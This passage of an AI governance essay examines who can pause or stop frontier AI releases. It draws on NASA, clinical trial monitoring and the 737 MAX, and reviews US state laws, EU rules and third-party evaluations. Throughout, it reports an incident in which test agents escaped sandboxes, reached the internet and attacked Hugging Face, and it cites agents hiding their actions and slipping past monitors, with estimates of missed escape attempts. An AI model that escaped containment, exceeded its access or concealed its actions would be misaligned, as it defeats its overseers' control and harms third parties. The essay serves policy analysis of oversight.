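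The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI meet only some of these conditions. Anthropic's outside reviewers receive a risk report after the chief executive has approved it, so its staff already have a conclusion to defend. OpenAI's timing is better, because its training team must answer a dissent report before senior leaders review the safety case. But the team is giving its answer to its own leaders, and it can probably guess what they want to hear.

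### New systems and rare catastrophes

Past decisions about AI models can often serve as a reference class for decisions about a new one, even if its developer objects that nothing like it has existed before. Companies have often declared a sandbox secure, judged an alert harmless or restarted a test after a repair, and someone can count how often they were wrong. The objection is partly right about the model itself, but novelty is a reason for a larger correction. The Treasury applies its highest uplift to the group that includes leading-edge projects.

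Small numbers limit what such a record can show. If none of ten similar decisions had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. The record could also mislead if a new model were much more capable than the earlier ones. A developer should therefore treat the outside view as a starting point, and be slower to lower that estimate of risk than to raise it.

The objection that catastrophes are too rare to score is correct. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per release and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. Even if the first is right, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 releases will pass without a catastrophe. After each safe release, the experts' Brier scores would differ by only about one millionth, so no company could learn in time which expert to believe.

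Forecasts of smaller events can be checked much sooner. Before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, its staff could have written down the probability that an agent would reach the internet within a week. Agents did so within about a day. A forecast of 2 percent would have scored 0.96, close to the worst possible, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the agents' activity until 19 July, so the forecast would have helped only if someone had been responsible for checking whether an agent had reached the internet.

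A developer can also estimate the probability of a rare danger by splitting it into more common steps. Suppose it believes that an agent tries to escape in 1 run out of 100, that its monitor misses 1 attempt in 20, and that staff notice too late in 1 out of 10 missed cases. Multiplying these gives one uncontrolled escape in 20,000 runs. In a month with 200,000 runs, the developer should expect about 2,000 attempts, 100 of which the monitor misses. If a separate search of the logs finds that the monitor missed 500, the estimate of uncontrolled escapes should rise fivefold, even if no agent has done harm.

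Multiplying the probabilities of the steps underestimates the risk if the safeguards tend to fail together. For example, a model that can fool the monitor may also be able to avoid attracting staff's attention. The developer also can't observe how often an uncontrolled escape would lead to a catastrophe. Checking its intermediate forecasts can therefore show that it is overconfident about the earlier steps, but can't confirm its estimate of the whole risk.

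Near misses are useful for the same reason, but people can interpret them as good news. NASA took O-rings that had eroded without failing as evidence of a safety margin. To avoid this, a developer could define a near miss in advance and record how many it expects. Suppose it expects one unauthorised connection to the internet per year, and four happen in six months. If the connections are independent and its estimate is right, the chance of four or more is about 0.2 percent. The developer should conclude that its estimate was probably wrong, even if all four connections were harmless.

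## Who should be able to stop a decision that everyone inside supports?

A sincerely overconfident company may honestly consider a correct warning from outside and still reject it, because its staff believe they know better. Red teams, scored forecasts and embedded assessors can all produce better warnings, but someone who doesn't share the company's confidence must also have the power to make the company wait.

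Other fields have assigned the power to stop a decision in different ways. After the Columbia accident, NASA gave a separate group of engineers control of its technical standards. Medical researchers let independent committees recommend stopping a clinical trial. The FAA, by contrast, let Boeing's employees approve much of the company's own 737 MAX airliner.

| | Who holds the evidence | Who has to prove their case | Who decides |
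|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authority | The shuttle programme, though the authority's engineers can see its data | The programme, if it wants to depart from a standard | The authority, unless NASA's administrator overrules it |
| Trial monitoring committee | The committee, while researchers and patients don't know who got the drug | Anyone who wants to stop early, usually against limits set in advance | The trial's sponsor, on the committee's advice |
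| 737 MAX certification | Boeing | Boeing on paper, but often the FAA in practice | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, on the matters it delegated |

### A recorded objection at NASA

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended that a single body control the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund this body directly and give it no responsibility for schedules or costs. A team that had spent years explaining why foam strikes were acceptable would then have to convince engineers who gained nothing from a launch. By 2005 NASA had given the role to its chief engineer.

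In June 2006, NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery, although foam could still come off some small ramps on the fuel tank. At the final review, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that NASA might lose the shuttle to foam damage, but not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until they were rescued. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely in July.

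One safe flight is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. But he knew about the objection and had to answer it in public, whereas the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The authority still could not stop the launch. Griffin was responsible for finishing the space station as well as for safety, so the schedule pressure that the board had tried to shield the authority from still affected the person above it.

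### Committees that see the results first

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group as they come in and can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how such a committee can correct a sincere belief. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Because encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, many doctors assumed that the drugs saved lives. In 1989 the trial's committee recommended taking patients off both drugs because too many were dying. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

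Doctors had been measuring the wrong thing, just as an AI company's test can measure the wrong ability. The committee only needed to count deaths in two groups, which did not require understanding the heart better than the cardiologists did. It could do this before anyone with a stake in the drugs could explain the numbers away.

Committees also have to avoid stopping trials by mistake. If a committee checked a drug with no effect five times as results came in, using the usual 1 in 20 standard for significance each time, it would wrongly find a difference about 14 percent of the time. Committees therefore tend to set much stricter limits for early checks, although many will stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

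A trial's monitoring board has limited formal power, because the sponsor usually appoints and pays its members and makes the final decision. But the members have seen the data, so the sponsor can't easily dismiss their concerns. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in an American trial. The monitoring board told the company and a US government institute that the figure might be based on outdated information, and the institute published the concern within a day. AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76 percent that week.

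An AI developer could copy part of this by agreeing on the limits for stopping in advance, then letting outsiders see the results of its final safety tests before its executives do. This would work best for tests with a clear result, such as whether an agent reached the internet, and less well for catastrophes, because nobody can compare how often they happen in two groups.

### Boeing's delegated approval

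Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had authorised roughly 1,500 Boeing employees to check the company's work on its behalf, and had fewer than 50 of its own staff overseeing them. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA engineers did not know. In 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The FAA could still have refused to certify the aircraft, but it didn't know enough to see a reason to.

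Part of the failure looks like sincere overconfidence. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. It kept that assumption even after one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic". Another part was deception. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA staff who decided what training airline pilots would need, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Employees acting for the FAA were poorly placed to catch either problem because they worked for Boeing and got much of their information from it.

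After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA also put the burden of proof on the wrong side by requiring evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before grounding it. Its own analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Two days after the second crash, the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding", although China and several other countries had already grounded the aircraft pending evidence that it was safe. The FAA grounded it the next day.

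Congress tightened the system in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf at large manufacturers. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because no American regulator has to certify a model before its release.

### OpenAI's committee

Of the bodies above company management, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a release. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* states that company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee can delay a release until they address its concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Fortune (2025) reports that California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new corporate structure.

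The committee has used this power. An update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had often caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. This is fairly strong evidence that the committee can make OpenAI wait. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or whether it acted on its own doubts or on doubts that staff had already raised.

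The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the people it oversees for information. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff, and its members are part-time directors. If OpenAI's leaders sincerely believe a model is safe, their briefing will make it sound safe. The leaders who responded to the compromised server on 5 July 2026 did not know about the agents' message board, so they could not have told the committee about it. It is unclear whether anyone else did.

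Kolter was also the only member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who did not sit on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required a second such director by late October 2026, and in September OpenAI had not yet named one. Under the same agreements, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. That rule guards much better against knowing compromises than against motivated reasoning, because directors who want a release to succeed can sincerely conclude that the mission requires it.

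OpenAI sometimes holds back a model without being told to. It did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes to OpenAI's own researchers. The company deserves credit for listening to them, but the case can't show what would have happened if the researchers had been as confident as everyone else.

### Anthropic's Trust

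The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power is less direct. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees help choose the board. When Anthropic appointed the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan as a director, it announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) adds that the trustees receive advance notice of certain important board actions.

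A majority of the board could replace the chief executive, so the Trust could in principle change the company's decisions. But replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to question one release. The Trust's power to demand an outside review of a risk report is better suited to catching honest mistakes, because the trustees can use it without believing that anyone has done wrong.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The stockholders might never do this, and the clause also protects the company from trustees who behave badly. Still, trustees might hesitate to block a very profitable model if they expected to lose their powers as a result.

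### What the law requires

Governments have more durable powers than a company's own committee, but US states have mostly used them to make developers keep their promises. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | What a large developer must do | Who can question whether its safety framework is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Nobody has an express power to reject it |
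| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in final form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework with the same contents as California's | Possibly a new state office that can write rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year | The auditor can recommend better compliance but can't reject the framework |
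| The EU's AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, often by following a code of practice | The European Commission |

Requiring a company to follow its framework is very different from giving someone the power to question whether the framework is good enough. An auditor could accurately report that a company ran every hour-long test it had promised, but the report would be no help against an agent that becomes dangerous only on week-long tasks.

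Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring audits. Its law, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, explains any material departures from the law, and must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that delaying the audits until 2028 gives developers time to prepare.

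The assessment of internal controls is the part most likely to catch honest mistakes. An auditor examining OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked who had the authority to stop a test run and whether the on-call staff knew who that was. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat. It can also disregard the auditor's recommendations as long as it complies with the law.

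New York came closer to a test of adequacy. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state dispute a company's judgement directly. The final version drops that ban and requires frameworks identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But it also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that this office has broad authority to write and enforce rules. The office might use its rules to demand better tests, but nobody yet knows how much the law would let it require.

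Making a framework legally binding can also encourage a company to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to meet the Californian and European rules, alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is weaker because it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and mostly covers models released to the public. The models that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were running in internal tests. A company may have good reasons to keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious goals, but the state can then enforce only the less ambitious framework.

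Companies also decide what their frameworks mean and when to change them. After the break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that, on a plain reading of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's models had passed its critical threshold for hacking. The article noted that the wording left room for dispute, and OpenAI did not answer the question directly. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Outsiders can judge frameworks too: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed those of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. But no American state requires a company to answer such an assessment.

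### California after the break-in

The Hugging Face incident tested SB 53 in its first year. The state's position was that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

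In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the case is about deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under these laws, a court could order OpenAI to change how it works, which SB 53's fines cannot do.

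The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, but also that it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it may have deceived the public about its oversight, but if it missed them, it may have been sincerely overconfident. The court may have to decide which happened, and it can compel OpenAI to produce internal messages that would help it decide. Lawsuits are therefore a powerful way to investigate, but they are slow and usually begin after the harm.

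### The European rules

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes further in both respects. One of its measures is for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of this include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving risk assessors enough independence, and using anonymous surveys to check that employees feel able to raise concerns. These practices guard against honest error because they apply even when nobody has lied.

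They are also easy to satisfy superficially. A team that shares a mistaken belief may feel free to disagree but have no objections to raise. An outsider would need to look at how staff had handled actual objections, but Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments pay comparatively little attention to safety culture or to how companies govern risk.

The AI Act behind the code gives the European Commission powers that no American state has. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, it can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can therefore overrule even a company that fully followed its own framework. It has held these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. They may also do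 little about a danger that arises during internal testing in California, before anyone offers the model to Europeans.

### What companies do with outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the best evidence so far on how often companies act on the findings of outsiders who cannot compel them to. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and evaluation organisations, containing 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case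 involved binding action.

These figures probably exaggerate how often companies did nothing. Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem, or convincingly explained why the finding was wrong, would count as not having responded. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't tell what companies do with warnings than that companies ignore them.

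Rejecting a finding without explanation is still a serious problem, because others can't tell whether the reason was a bad one. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. However, when it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The same duty would suit AI companies. The developer would still make the decision, but a sincere company would have to explain its reasoning to people who could challenge it.

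### Investigating incidents

METR asked for something similar after the Hugging Face break-in, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly violated their intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents across several developers, including agents escaping sandboxes and trying to hide what they had done.

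Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether a particular training run had rewarded the behaviour. They would also ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

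In July, an investigator might have prevented the attack if given the power to keep OpenAI's tests paused until someone showed that the repairs addressed the cause. METR's proposal covers finding the cause but leaves open who could insist on a pause.

Most of METR's questions also concern the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, likewise want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can work out why it acted as it did. They follow the example of aviation, where investigators use a standard scheme to trace accidents from an individual's error back to poor supervision and the organisation's habits. To do the same for an AI company, investigators would also need staff messages and records of who approved a restart.

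### A standards body

The American state laws leave each developer to decide what counts as an adequate test. The US-led standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 could make that decision instead.

His model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), works because American stockbrokers can't easily leave it. Federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body with voluntary membership could publish an unwelcome result, but a company that sincerely thought the result was wrong could resign. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about failed checks, and a requirement to fix what the testers find.

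Congress could make some outside oversight compulsory. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Compulsory access would stop a company from turning evaluators away. But unless the evaluators could also delay a release, an overconfident company could hear their objections and go ahead anyway.

### How many false alarms are worth it?

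Anyone with the power to stop a release will sometimes stop a safe one. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous, and a reviewer stops 16 of those and 98 of the 980 safe ones. About 86 percent of the reviewer's stops would be mistakes, and the developers would probably conclude that the reviewer was incompetent.

The reviewer could still be worth having. Suppose each dangerous release would do $1 billion of harm on average, and stopping it prevents that harm. The reviewer then saves $16 billion. If each of the 114 stops is a short pause that costs $20 million, they cost about $2.3 billion in total. If each is a long delay that costs $500 million, they cost $57 billion, which is more than the reviewer saves. The break-even cost is about $140 million per stop.

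This suggests separating the power to pause from the power to prohibit. One reviewer could impose a short pause on modest evidence, and a second body could then investigate further and decide whether to extend it. If the second body cleared 90 of the 98 safe releases and kept 15 of the 16 dangerous ones on hold, only 23 releases would face long delays. The pauses and delays together would cost about $13.8 billion and save $15 billion. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but mistakes are much easier to tolerate when the first step is a short, cheap pause.

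Embedded assessors are good candidates to order the initial pause, because they can see a problem while it is still small. The pause might last a few days and end automatically unless a second body extended it. That body needs to be independent of the company, since it will have to overrule people who sincerely believe they are right. A public regulator fits best, although a board committee with its own technical staff would improve on what most companies have.

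False alarms do harm that the arithmetic leaves out. Delaying a useful model hurts the people it would have helped, and staff may start to treat pauses as routine. A developer that has to wait while its rivals continue may also fall behind less careful companies, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its commitment to pause. A regulator can reduce that problem by applying the same rule to every developer in its market, but it can't apply the rule to developers abroad.

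### Do regulators know enough to overrule developers?

The strongest practical case for leaving decisions to developers is that they understand their models best. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, notes that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that rules written too early can entrench ineffective policies. AEI argues for starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Regulators and companies also compete for the same few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

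The 737 MAX partly supports this argument, because the FAA's legal power was of little use without engineers who understood MCAS. But the FAA responded to that shortage by relying more on Boeing, which made it less able to notice Boeing's mistakes. A regulator that stops judging a technology for itself will find it hard to develop the expertise to do so.

How much a regulator must know also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that has to show a model is dangerous needs to understand it about as well as the developer does, but if the developer has to show the model is safe, the regulator needs only to recognise a gap in the argument. For example, METR could see without having built Claude Opus 4.6 that a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50 percent" could not rule much out. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticises current evaluations for putting the burden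 on the wrong side, since companies may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous.

A developer could reasonably have to answer specific objections, such as that agents could leave a repaired sandbox by another route. Requiring developers to prove that a new model is completely safe would go too far, because nobody can do so, and a regulator that demanded proof could block every model.

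Regulators can also be sincerely overconfident, or cite safety when their reasons are political. They should have to give written reasons for each decision they stop, name the evidence that would let it proceed, and record how their past decisions turned out. A developer could then appeal to someone who had no part in the regulator's decision. Such appeals might often succeed, in which case the model would reach users a few weeks late.
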